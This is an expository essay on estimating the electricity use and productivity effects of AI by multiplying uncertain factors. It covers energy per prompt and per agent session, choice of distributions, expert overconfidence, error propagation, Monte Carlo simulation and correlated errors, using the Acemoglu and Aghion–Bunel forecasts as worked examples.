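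Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer run from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a hundredfold spread. The five that describe a typical large commercial service and count roughly the same equipment all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Much of the apparent disagreement came from differing definitions, so using the whole spread as the range for a typical service would badly overstate the uncertainty.

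But the typical chat answer is the wrong quantity for a total.

### Why a total needs the mean

As with the toy chatbot's electricity bill, calculating a total requires the mean, and energy per prompt is too skewed for the median to replace it. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which pulls the mean away from what a typical user's prompt consumes. The median is a good choice for telling a user about one prompt, but it leaves out the energy-heavy prompts that matter most for a power bill.

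Google's figure is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the median across all prompts. Google calculates this average for each of its models, ranks the models by it, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. A few enormous requests to that model therefore raise the figure, but a less popular model that uses ten times as much energy doesn't affect it.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request, from casual chat to hard problem-solving. The median request used 0.297 watt-hours, close to the published figures, but the mean was 0.797. The top 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity. For a billion requests a day, the median would give 108 gigawatt-hours a year and the mean 291 (own arithmetic).

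A lognormal distribution describes these results fairly well. By the formula used for the toy chain, a mean 2.68 times the median implies a log standard deviation of

√(2 × ln 2.68) ≈ 1.4

A lognormal with that spread would put one request in twenty above 3.0 watt-hours, and the simulation has 2.8 (own arithmetic).

This 1.4 describes how much one request differs from another, and those differences average out over a billion requests. The factor's uncertainty in a chain should be that of its mean, so it would be a mistake to use 1.4 there. Garland and Heneghan separate the two in their simulation. For each simulated institution, they draw one model design and one error term for their own model, and keep both for all the institution's requests. To estimate the size of that error, they compared predicted with measured processing speeds for 13 cases not used in fitting, and got a log standard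 deviation of 0.46.

They also found that people count visible prompts when they should count calls to the model. One prompt can set off several calls when software plans, searches and checks its work. Multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of visible prompts understated a university's consumption by a factor of about 3.4 in 2026, and by about 15 in their scenario of heavy use in 2030.

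### Agents

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, make the tail much longer. Estimates for them vary far more than those for chat.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used the logs of his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The logs give exact token counts, but no AI company publishes energy per token, so he took Epoch's estimate for very long queries and split it between kinds of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the figures for stored text were reasonable. His median session came to 41 watt-hours. In August 2026, Zeke Hausfather did much the same with his own logs in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He estimated about 600 watt-hours for the median session, with a range of 250 to 1,200, and an average of 150 watt-hours per prompt he typed.

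The fifteenfold gap between the two comes mostly from how the two men used the tool, since Hausfather's median session processed about 17 times as many tokens (own arithmetic). Energy per token is uncertain mainly because of the text that an agent rereads at every step, which made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens. He assumed that rereading uses 10% as much energy as reading new text, and his range comes from varying this between 1% and 25%.

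*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reported a laboratory measurement of about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, for one task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. That is more than the average for either a prompt or a session. But the server ran one agent at a time, which is far less efficient than processing many requests together, as commercial services do. The figure is a useful ceiling for tasks of that size on similar equipment, but it is probably a poor guide to the commercial average.

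Suppose one prompt in a hundred goes to an agent and uses 150 watt-hours, and the rest use 0.34 watt-hours, Bahi's figure for a short chat answer. The mean is then 1.84 watt-hours, more than five times the typical figure, and agents use four-fifths of the energy (own arithmetic). Nobody knows the real share of agent prompts well enough to combine the two kinds into one "energy per prompt", so an analyst should count chat prompts and agent tasks separately and give each its own energy factor.

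For chat alone, including the slower "reasoning" answers, 0.3 to 3 watt-hours is a defensible 90% interval for the mean energy per prompt. The mean would reach 2.5 watt-hours only if half the prompts got reasoning answers at Bahi's 4.7 watt-hours each (own arithmetic). Nearly all the evidence for the 4.7 figure comes from one modelling study, which is a reason not to set the upper bound any lower.

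### Choosing a shape

A range also needs a shape, because two analysts can agree on its ends and still disagree about how likely the values in between are. The table compares the usual choices. Where applicable, the last column gives the mean each shape implies for 0.3 to 3 watt-hours (own arithmetic). Those two numbers are the ends of a 90% interval for the lognormal and hard limits for the other shapes.

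| Shape | What the analyst supplies | When it fits | Mean, in watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | lowest and highest value | narrow range, no reason to prefer any part of it | 1.65 |
| Log-uniform | lowest and highest value | the right order of magnitude is itself in doubt | 1.17 |
| Triangular | lowest, most likely and highest value | rough expert judgement with firm limits | 1.42 (most likely value 0.95) |
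| Lognormal | 90% interval | positive quantity, could be several times higher or lower | 1.21 |
| Beta | mean and a measure of concentration | share between 0 and 100% | – |

A uniform distribution isn't neutral for a tenfold range such as 0.3 to 3 watt-hours. It puts 74% of the probability above 1 watt-hour because most of the range's width is there. A log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling the same probability, puts 48% above 1. Choosing the uniform raises the mean by about 40% without any evidence to justify the increase.

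The triangular distribution has a different weakness. It allows nothing beyond its ends, so it works only when they are the lowest and highest possible values, and people asked for those usually give something closer to a plausible low and a plausible high. The lognormal is safer because it leaves 5% of the probability beyond each end, but it can produce impossible values for a share. For example, a lognormal for the share of work open to AI will sometimes give 130%.

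Garland and Heneghan use all five distributions. They give the share of staff and students who use AI each week a beta distribution, because it must lie between 0 and 100%. Messages per user per week get a triangular distribution, with a minimum of 10, a most likely value of 30 and a maximum of 50 for 2026, because they had only a few reported averages. For the extra text that an agent pulls in at each step, they use a log-uniform distribution from 3,000 to 50,000 tokens, which they describe as a broad modelling range and not a measurement. Data centre overhead gets a lognormal distribution, and the mix of tasks gets a uniform one within limits.

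The beta also suits the labour saving, since the factor covers only tasks where AI helps and no saving can exceed 100%. Analysts often write it with a mean μ and a concentration κ, as Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), where a larger κ means a narrower distribution. With a mean of one third and a κ of 6, this becomes Beta(2, 4), which has a median of 31% and a 90% interval of 8 to 66%, the range chosen above. Any spreadsheet can draw samples from it. A beta would be wrong if the factor covered every task where people use AI, including those it slows down, because a beta can't take negative values. A lognormal for the ratio of time with AI to time without it would allow both savings and slowdowns.

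### Experts' ranges are too narrow

Every range so far depends on judgement, and people tend to set their ranges too narrow. Before METR released the results of its 2025 trial, its researchers described the design to economists and machine learning experts and asked them to predict the result. The economists expected tasks to take 39% less time with AI, and the machine learning experts expected 38% less. The trial found that tasks took 19% more time. An economist who had allowed for an error of 50% either way on the predicted time ratio of 0.61 would still have missed the actual ratio of 1.19 (own arithmetic).

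Forecasters do about as badly when researchers ask them for ranges instead of single predictions. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, compared American financial executives' forecasts of stock market returns with actual returns. The executives gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80% (own arithmetic).

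Training people to set ranges helps only partly. In experiments published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students factual questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers. Around 40% of the true answers fell outside. After the students saw their results and tried new questions, the misses fell to roughly a fifth, still far above the 2% expected. The students also got their scores within days, while someone forecasting AI's effect on productivity in 2035 will wait nine years.

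An easier remedy is to suppose that the true value lies outside the range and write down the most likely reason. For the 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours, the obvious reason was that few people ask a chatbot for several pages of text. Cutting the answer from 2,000 tokens to 500 lowers the estimate to about 0.75 watt-hours, even with the same chip and model (own arithmetic), so the exercise should have ruled out a range of "3, give or take a factor of two".

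## Combining the ranges: formulas, extremes and Monte Carlo simulation

Once every factor has a range, the analyst has to combine the ranges into one for the product. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives an *all-extremes range*. This range is nearly always too wide, because it covers cases in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction by the largest possible amount.

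If three factors each have a 90% interval from half their median to twice their median, the all-extremes range for their product runs from an eighth of the median to eight times the median. If the three errors are independent, high values of one factor will often be offset by low values of another, so the 90% interval for the product runs only from about 0.3 to 3.3 times the median.

### How independent errors cancel

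The 3.3 comes from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln(A × B × C) = ln A + ln B + ln C

Write a, b and c for the errors in the three logarithms, meaning the distance of each from its average. The variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of (a + b + c)². Multiplying out the bracket gives a² + b² + c² plus cross terms such as 2ab. When the errors are independent, the average of ab equals the average of a times the average of b, and both of those are zero. So the cross terms drop out, and the variances of the logarithms add:

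log standard deviation of the product = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

An estimate whose 90% interval is a factor of 2 in either direction has a log standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. Multiplying three such independent estimates gives a log standard deviation of √3 × 0.42, or 0.73. The combined 90% interval is then a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.73), or 3.3, in either direction.

The 1.645 cancels, so the combined "factor of" can be found by taking the natural logarithm of each factor's "factor of", squaring the logarithms, adding them, taking the square root and raising e to the result. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* (Grilo, 2024) gives a version of this shortcut for lognormal distributions, using the ratio between any two percentiles, such as the 95th and the 5th.

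The gap between the two methods grows quickly with the number of factors. Four factors, each uncertain by 2x, give an uncertainty of 16x when all are set to their extremes and 4x as a 90% interval. With eight factors, the figures are 256x and about 7x (own arithmetic).

An all-extremes range is still useful to anyone who needs a worst case. In the three-factor example, if the factors are independent and lognormal, it has a 99.6% chance of containing the true product. It is also the right range if the errors are perfectly correlated. But most readers will take a published "low to high" as a range of plausible outcomes, and for independent factors it is much wider than that.

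Adding squares also means that the most uncertain input largely determines the uncertainty of the result. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 2, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 11, not 20. Learning the second input exactly would only reduce the 11 to 10.

These formulas are exact when the factors are lognormal. For other distributions, the combined log standard deviation is still exact, but the 1.645 multiplier is approximate. It is usually close enough, because the sum of several independent factors' logs tends towards a bell curve. It may not be if one factor is much wider than the rest and far from lognormal.

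### Adding percentages instead

Laboratories usually skip the logarithms and work with percentage errors. The standard reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), gives a general rule for independent inputs. The rule multiplies each input's standard deviation by how much the result changes per unit of that input. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squares of these products to estimate the result's standard deviation.

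For a product, a 1% change in any factor changes the result by 1%, so the rule becomes very simple. Relative errors add in quadrature, which means that their squares add:

(relative error of the product)² ≈ (relative error of A)² + (relative error of B)²

Two factors that are each uncertain by 10% give a product that is uncertain by about 14%.

The rule is an approximation that works for small errors, because it treats the formula as a straight line near the best estimate. The statistician Leo Goodman published the exact version in 1960. For two independent quantities x and y with means E(x) and E(y) and variances V(x) and V(y), it is

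V(xy) = E(x)² V(y) + E(y)² V(x) + V(x) V(y)

The approximate rule includes the first two terms but omits the last, so the variance it gives is always too small. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) derives the formula again and shows that it holds even without full independence, as long as the mean and variance of y don't depend on x.

The exact formula adds 1 to each factor's squared relative error, multiplies the results together and subtracts 1, which gives the squared relative error of the product. It works for any number of independent factors. With two errors of 10%, the exact answer is 14.18% and the approximate one 14.14%, a negligible difference. With two errors of 100%, the answers are 173% and 141% (own arithmetic).

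Errors of 100% are common in estimates about AI. For example, the three-value version of the toy chatbot's energy per prompt had a standard deviation slightly larger than its mean. The quadrature rule suits a chain whose factors are all well measured, but logarithms or the exact formula are safer for most of the chains here.

### Aghion and Bunel's ranges

Aghion and Bunel's forecast in *AI and Growth* (2024) uses Acemoglu's formula, but with a range for three of the four factors. They took the ends of each range from published studies and picked one value from each range for their headline figure.

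| Factor | Low end | High end | Value behind the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.185, from an International Labour Organization study of advanced countries | 0.68, the UK figure in an International Monetary Fund study | 0.60, the US figure in the IMF study |
| Profitable share | 0.23, Svanberg and colleagues at current costs | 0.80, if costs fall 50% a year | 0.50, if costs fall 22% a year |
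| Labour saving | 0.27, Acemoglu's average of two experiments | 0.40, an average of three experiments | 0.40 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The exposure range is wide mostly because the two studies measure different things. The labour organisation's researchers rated individual tasks, while the IMF's rated the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel note that the IMF figure is a share of tasks, not GDP, and assume the two shares are close.

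The 50% annual fall in costs behind the upper profitable share is based on the growth of computing power, which had been doubling every nine or ten months. Doubling computing power may not halve the cost, however, because of energy prices and diminishing returns. The 22% figure comes from a study of what computing time actually costs.

For the labour saving, they put back the Copilot trial that Acemoglu had left out. They also used 25% for customer service, the level reached after a few months, instead of the first month's 14%. The labour share of 0.57 comes from Acemoglu's draft, which supports the guess that his later switch to 0.535 explains his revised total. Using 0.535 would lower every figure below by about 6%.

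Multiplying the ends gives the all-extremes range:

0.185 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0065, or 0.07 percentage points a year

0.68 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.1240, or 1.24 percentage points a year

The low end is essentially Acemoglu's own forecast, since three of its four numbers are his. The headline is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684, or 0.68 percentage points a year

Aghion and Bunel's main text calls 0.68 a "baseline scenario", which is more accurate than their abstract's description of it as a median estimate. They attached no probabilities to their ranges, so the figure isn't a median. Calculating the median their ranges imply requires choosing a distribution for each factor and combining the distributions.

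### Simulating the chain

*Monte Carlo simulation* does this by brute force, and its thousands of random draws show how likely each result is, given the ranges. The GUM has a supplement on the method, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Applied to Aghion and Bunel's chain, its procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a distribution for each factor and a number of draws.
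2. For each draw, pick a random value for exposure, profitable share and labour saving. The labour share stays at 0.57.
3. Multiply the four numbers, then multiply by 10 to turn a ten-year fraction into percentage points a year.
4. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
5. Take their average and standard deviation.
6. Read off the values 5% and 95% of the way up the sorted list. These are the ends of the 90% interval, and the value halfway up is the median.

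A spreadsheet is enough to run the simulation. The formula `=0.185*(0.68/0.185)^RAND()` draws exposure from a log-uniform distribution, where RAND produces a random number between 0 and 1. If the random numbers for the three uncertain factors are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the factors are about 0.24, 0.55 and 0.33, and the result is 0.25 points a year. Each further row draws new random numbers and gives a different result.

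The choice of distribution is a problem here. In *When input distributions are unknown*, Ferson and Akçakaya write that one of the main criticisms of probabilistic risk assessment is that input distributions are missing, and they note that analysts often have to assume them. When only a lower and an upper limit are known, the GUM advises treating every value in between as equally likely. In its example, the thermal expansion of copper, the limits are within 5% of each other, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters. The shape matters much more for Aghion and Bunel's ranges for exposure and profitable share, where the upper limits are more than three times the lower ones.

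The table therefore gives results for several choices, with independent draws (own calculation). In the last row, each range is a 90% interval rather than a pair of hard limits.

| Distribution for each factor | Median | Mean | 90% interval | Where 0.68 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.285 | 0.33 | 0.12–0.69 | 95th percentile |
| Uniform | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.15–0.82 | 87th percentile |
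| Lognormal | 0.285 | 0.33 | 0.11–0.72 | 94th percentile |

All of these are much narrower than 0.07 to 1.24, the range from combining the extremes. With log-uniform inputs, values between 0.69 and 1.24 cover nearly half of that range but have only a 5% probability. The probability that the true figure is above 1 is under 1% for both log-uniform and uniform inputs.

### Why 0.68 is not in the middle

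Most of the values behind the headline are high in their ranges. The 0.60 for exposure is 84% of the way from the bottom of its range to the top. The 0.40 for the labour saving is the top of its range, so it can't be the median of any ordinary distribution over that range. Only the 0.50 for the profitable share is near the middle. Changing only the labour saving, to its midpoint of 0.335, would lower the headline from 0.68 to 0.57 (own arithmetic).

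Aghion and Bunel think generative AI has improved faster than computer vision, so firms will find it profitable more often than the vision study implies. Anyone who accepts this should give more weight to the top of the range, which would raise the median. But it is better to make this adjustment openly in the distributions than to choose high values and call their product a median.

When the ranges in a product are wide, the midpoint of the all-extremes range is always well above the median, because the high end is much further from the median than the low end is. The 0.68 is also close to that midpoint, 0.655, but this doesn't show that it is central.

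Later writers tend to quote the headline estimate without its range. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) compare forecasts of labour productivity growth and list Acemoglu at 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel at about 1. The second figure is presumably 0.68 multiplied by the usual 1.5 to convert TFP into output per hour. The same conversion turns the log-uniform median into 0.43, so the listed figure is more than twice the median calculated from the ranges.

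Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 is lower than at least 99% of the simulation's draws under each of the three distributions, because the input ranges allow little or nothing below his values. Anyone who thinks he could be right should extend the ranges downwards. The later figure of 11% from Li and colleagues is one good reason to lower the bottom of the range for the profitable share.

Aghion and Bunel also make an estimate that doesn't use the chain. They suppose that AI will raise labour productivity growth by about as much as it rose during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s (1.3 points) or the US computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s (0.8 points). Dividing these figures by 1.5 gives a TFP gain of 0.5 to 0.9 points a year (own arithmetic), well above the chain's median. This is weak evidence because it assumes that AI belongs with the most important technologies of the past century,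 but it is some reason to suspect that the chain leaves something out.

A newer estimate is closer to the historical one. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 US industries, combines them in a model of the whole economy and estimates up to 0.9 points of annual TFP growth. To reach 0.9 with Aghion and Bunel's formula, the factors would have to average about 90% of their highest values (own arithmetic).

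### Small leanings add up

Choosing several values from the same side of their ranges, high or low, moves the product further toward that extreme than most people expect. Suppose a cautious analyst multiplies four independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors and sets each at its 25th percentile, which leaves a one in four chance that the factor is lower. The logarithm of each factor is then 0.67 standard deviations below its median. The four shortfalls add up to 4 × 0.67 = 2.7 of one factor's standard deviations, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √4 = 2 times as large. On the log scale, the product is therefore 1.35 standard deviations below its median, at about the 9th percentile.

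If each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of 2, its 25th percentile is 25% below its median. An analyst who multiplies the four 25th percentiles to be a little cautious gets an estimate 68% below the product of the medians (own arithmetic).

Risk assessors have long worried about combining extreme values, because regulators like to use cautious values for every input. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that if you set several independent factors at the same upper percentile, their product is at a higher percentile, sometimes substantially so. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) examines the same effect by comparing such estimates with the full distribution from a simulation. If four independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors are each set at their 95th percentile, their product is above its 99.9th percentile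 (own arithmetic).

So analysts should use a middle value for each factor and leave any caution to the final step, where they can report the 25th percentile of the product. Means are the safest values to multiply, because the mean of a product of independent factors always equals the product of their means. Medians also multiply exactly when the factors are lognormal or log-uniform, which is why the 0.285 needs no simulation, but they usually don't for other distributions.

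### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think this problem discredits the whole method. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the name *multiple-stage fallacy* to listing the stages an event has to pass through, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a very small number. His example was an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplied to about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

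Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. First, people forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. If Trump had already won the early primaries, Silver's view of the race would have been wrong, so the remaining stages should have looked much more likely. Second, people miss other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding more stages can push the product as low as they like.

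The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is more careful about the example. It says that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015, and that Silver's error was assigning 50% to each of the last two stages.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier stages had gone well, that he had looked for other routes and found them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's text complained that the fallacy's name doesn't distinguish the claim that people make these mistakes from the claim that splitting an event into stages is itself a mistake. Another, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament,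 recalled that its best forecasters routinely split questions up this way.

The critics are right that multiplying probabilities gives the correct answer if each one assumes the earlier stages happened, just as shares multiply correctly if each is a share of what remains after the previous factor. One wrong forecast of a primary election can't show that the method fails in general. But Yudkowsky's list of three mistakes is a good one, and all of them turn up in estimates of AI's impact.

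The conditioning mistake is to combine the profitable share for today's AI with the exposure for a much better future AI. If AI can do 68% of work, it is probably also cheap enough to use on more than 23% of it. The missing routes are those Acemoglu leaves out, and Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's help with research too. They say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound, but that weak competition among AI suppliers could instead make it too high.

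The pull towards the middle is strongest for shares nobody has measured. Suppose a sceptic adds two factors to Aghion and Bunel's chain, the share of firms that adopt AI and the share of saved time they put to use, and sets both at 0.7 for lack of data. The median falls from 0.285 to 0.14 (own arithmetic). Both obstacles are real, but the profitable share may already account for the first and the measured saving for the second, and describing the same obstacles in more detail shouldn't halve the estimate.

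One way to catch this is to estimate part of the product directly. The product of the first two factors is the share of all work that firms will profitably give to AI within ten years. Acemoglu's numbers give 4.6%, the log-uniform medians about 15%, and Aghion and Bunel's chosen values 30% (own arithmetic). A reader who finds 4.6% absurdly low, or 30% absurdly high, has a reason to doubt the underlying factors that was hard to see when looking at each one separately.

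The headline of 0.68 shows that leaning can also push an estimate up. Sceptics aren't the only people who do it.

### When the formula is enough

Simulation adds very little for a plain product of independent factors, as applying the logarithm rule by hand to Aghion and Bunel's ranges shows. The GUM gives the standard deviation of a uniform distribution as its width divided by √12. Applied to the logarithms of the ranges, this gives 0.38 for exposure, 0.36 for the profitable share and 0.11 for the saving, which combine to 0.53. With a median of 0.285, the 90% interval is 0.12 to 0.68 (own arithmetic), against 0.12 to 0.69 from the full calculation.

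The plain percentage method does worse here. Goodman's formula gives the correct standard deviation for the uniform inputs, 0.21 around a mean of 0.43. But adding and subtracting 1.645 standard deviations gives 0.08 to 0.77, while the true interval is 0.15 to 0.82 (own arithmetic). The error comes from assuming that the product follows a symmetric bell curve.

OIML recommends running both the formula and the simulation in cases of doubt and comparing the ends of the two intervals. If they agree to the precision needed, the formula can be used for that problem and for similar ones later. Governments have the same choice when they estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, which they do by multiplying an activity, such as fuel burned, by the emissions per unit. Slides on these estimates from the United Nations climate secretariat, UNFCCC (2025), list both error propagation and Monte Carlo simulation.

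Simulation becomes necessary when the calculation is more than a product. A common case is an input with a cap. If an analyst gives the profitable share a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.6 and an uncertainty of a factor of 2, about one draw in nine will be above 100% (own arithmetic). In a simulation, the analyst can set those draws to 100% or draw again, but the logarithm rule allows neither.

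*Thresholds* matter even more. Suppose the company behind the toy chatbot has a contract for 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and has to buy anything beyond that on the open market. The median estimate of its use is 365 gigawatt-hours, so a budget based on that point estimate would include nothing for extra purchases. But because energy per prompt is uncertain, use exceeds 500 gigawatt-hours in 37% of draws, and the average extra purchase across all draws is about 250 gigawatt-hours (own calculation).

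*Sums of products* need simulation too, because the logarithm rule works for each product but no equally simple rule gives the percentiles of their sum. Examples are Acemoglu's split between easy and hard tasks and an electricity estimate that counts chat prompts and agent tasks separately. The means still add, so an analyst who only wants the mean doesn't need a simulation.

The point estimate is still useful because anyone can check it by multiplying four numbers, whereas checking a simulation requires the distributions and preferably the code. The 0.68 is easy to criticise because Aghion and Bunel printed the four numbers that produced it. Forecasters should publish the middle value of every factor, and the product of those values, alongside the interval.

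### How many draws

Random draws give slightly different answers each time. The variation shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so a hundred times as many draws make the answer ten times as precise. To find the minimum number of draws, OIML suggests dividing 10,000 by the probability outside the interval, which gives 100,000 draws for a 90% interval. It also says a million draws will often get a 95% interval right to one or two significant digits. For a simple model, a million draws took a few seconds on a personal computer in 2008.

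OIML also has a procedure for deciding how many draws to run. The user runs batches of at least 10,000 draws and records the mean, the standard deviation and the ends of the interval for each batch. The user adds batches until twice the standard error of each of these is smaller than the intended rounding. The ends of the interval take longest to settle, because few draws land near them.

For Aghion and Bunel's chain, 10,000 draws are enough. With log-uniform inputs, the upper end of 0.69 would typically be off by about 0.006, and a million draws would cut that to 0.0006 (own calculation). Both errors are small compared with the effect of the input ranges. The range of 0.27 to 0.40 for the labour saving covers only the difference between two ways of averaging the same few experiments. If the saving instead follows the Beta(2, 4) distribution suggested above, which has a 90% interval of 8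 to 66%, and exposure and the profitable share stay log-uniform, the 90% interval for the result widens from 0.12–0.69 to roughly 0.05–0.86 (own calculation). That is almost as wide, in proportion, as the all-extremes range that Aghion and Bunel published. Their published range was therefore too wide for the inputs they used, but only because those inputs understated the uncertainty.

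## Factors that move together

The simulation of Aghion and Bunel's forecast drew exposure, the profitable share and the labour saving independently. That is probably wrong, because better and cheaper AI would raise all three.

People use "correlation" for two separate problems in chained estimates. *Shared error* means that an analyst who guesses too low on one factor has probably guessed too low on the others, which widens the range but does not move the median. *Covariance inside an aggregate* means that industries or countries with a high value of one factor also tend to have a high value of another, which changes the estimate itself even if the analyst knows every number exactly.

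### Shared error

When the errors are correlated, the cross terms in the variance of the logarithms no longer drop out:

variance of ln(product) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃)

Here σ₁ is the log standard deviation of the first factor, and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the errors in the first and second. In Aghion and Bunel's chain, the log standard deviations are 0.38 for exposure, 0.36 for the profitable share and 0.11 for the saving, and their squares add up to 0.28. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the cross terms add another 0.22, which raises the log standard deviation of the product from 0.53 to 0.71.

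With perfect correlation, one random number sets all three factors, so they always fall at the same percentile of their ranges. The table compares the results for log-uniform ranges (own calculation).

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Median | Mean | 90% interval | Where 0.68 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.33 | 0.12–0.69 | 95th percentile |
| 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.36 | 0.09–0.91 | 89th percentile |
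| 1 | 0.285 | 0.40 | 0.08–1.07 | 80th percentile |

The mean rises because a draw with three high values adds more to the average than a draw with three low values takes away. Aghion and Bunel's headline estimate of 0.68 is still well above the middle of the distribution, but the chance of exceeding it rises from one in twenty to one in five.

Nobody has measured the correlation between these errors, so the 0.5 is a guess. Every pair of factors would have that correlation if one common cause accounted for half of the variance of each factor's logarithm and the other half were independent across factors. The obvious common cause is the pace of AI progress. A model that is better than forecasters expected can do more tasks and saves more time on each, and a cheaper one is worth using on more tasks.

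The correlation could also be negative. The two ends of Aghion and Bunel's exposure range come from studies that define exposure differently. A broad definition includes tasks that AI barely helps with, so firms would find a smaller share of tasks worth automating. With a correlation of −0.5 between exposure and the profitable share, and none with the saving, the interval narrows to about 0.15–0.54 (own calculation). The right correlation depends on what each range represents. For a ten-year forecast, where the largest unknown is how good AI will be, a positive correlation is much more plausible.

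Correlation also matters more when the ranges are wider. With the 8 to 66% range for the labour saving, the 90% interval for the whole chain is 0.05–0.86 when the factors are independent. With perfect correlation, it widens to 0.02–1.8 (own calculation).

Correlation between factors adds the most uncertainty in long chains, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of factors. Eight independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, give a product uncertain by a factor of about 7. If each of the 28 pairs has a correlation of 0.2, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 21, and with a correlation of 0.5, by a factor of 64 (own arithmetic). A modest correlation that would hardly matter in a chain of two factors prevents much of the cancelling of errors in a chain of eight.

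Negative correlation can remove most of the uncertainty in a product. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, multiplies two quantities with averages of 5 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. When the two always move together, the product has a standard deviation of 20.5. When they always move in opposite directions, it is 2.88, because one is 20% too high whenever the other is 20% too low. The mean changes much less, from 52 to 48. In some estimates of AI's electricity use, errors in chip counts and power per chip offset each other in this way.

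### Covariance inside an aggregate

Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size. In one, AI could do 10% of the work and firms adopt it for 10% of that. In the other, both figures are 30%. AI then does 1% of the work in the first sector and 9% in the second, which averages 5%. But multiplying average exposure (20%) by average adoption (20%) gives 4%.

The general rule is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

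where the covariance is the average of the two factors' deviations multiplied together. Here both factors are 10 points below average in one sector and 10 points above in the other, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the sector with high exposure had low adoption instead, the true figure would be 3%.

Every input in this example is known exactly, so widening the ranges would not correct the error, but multiplying within each sector before averaging would. Acemoglu weights exposure by wages for each occupation but then applies the same 23% profitable share to all of it, which assumes no covariance between exposure and the profitable share.

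There is good reason to expect some of these factors to move together. Automating a task saves more money where wages are high, and much of the work exposed to AI is in well-paid office jobs. Misch and colleagues tested the link between wages and AI use with official figures on firms in 30 European countries and 11 sectors. Each extra euro of hourly pay was associated with a share of firms using AI that was 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points higher. Electricity prices, market concentration and computer use made no clear difference.

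They used this result to adjust the 23%. US wages are about 50% higher than European ones, which implies adoption is about 5 points lower in Europe, or 18% on average. They then let adoption vary around that average, from about 8% in Bulgaria to 29% in Switzerland. This assumes that whatever makes more firms use AI also makes firms use it for more tasks, which is plausible but untested.

The covariance also depends on how the 18% is reached. The wage equation gives average adoption of 13.8% in 2023, with Bulgaria at 4% and Switzerland at 25.1%. Adding 4.2 points to every country gives the 8% and 29%. Multiplying every country by 18/13.8 would give about 5% and 33% (own arithmetic). Both methods give a European average of 18%, but multiplying spreads the countries further apart, so it gives more weight to those where AI can also do more of the work.

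Richer countries are more exposed to AI because they have more finance and other office-based services. When Misch and colleagues used Acemoglu's exposure measure and a 23% adoption rate for every country, the TFP gain was about 0.5% in Romania and nearly 1% in Luxembourg. In their preferred scenario, where adoption depends on wages, Luxembourg gains about 2%, more than four times as much as Romania. Part of that change comes from a broader exposure measure, but they attribute most of the differences between countries in this scenario to adoption, and less to the mix of industries.

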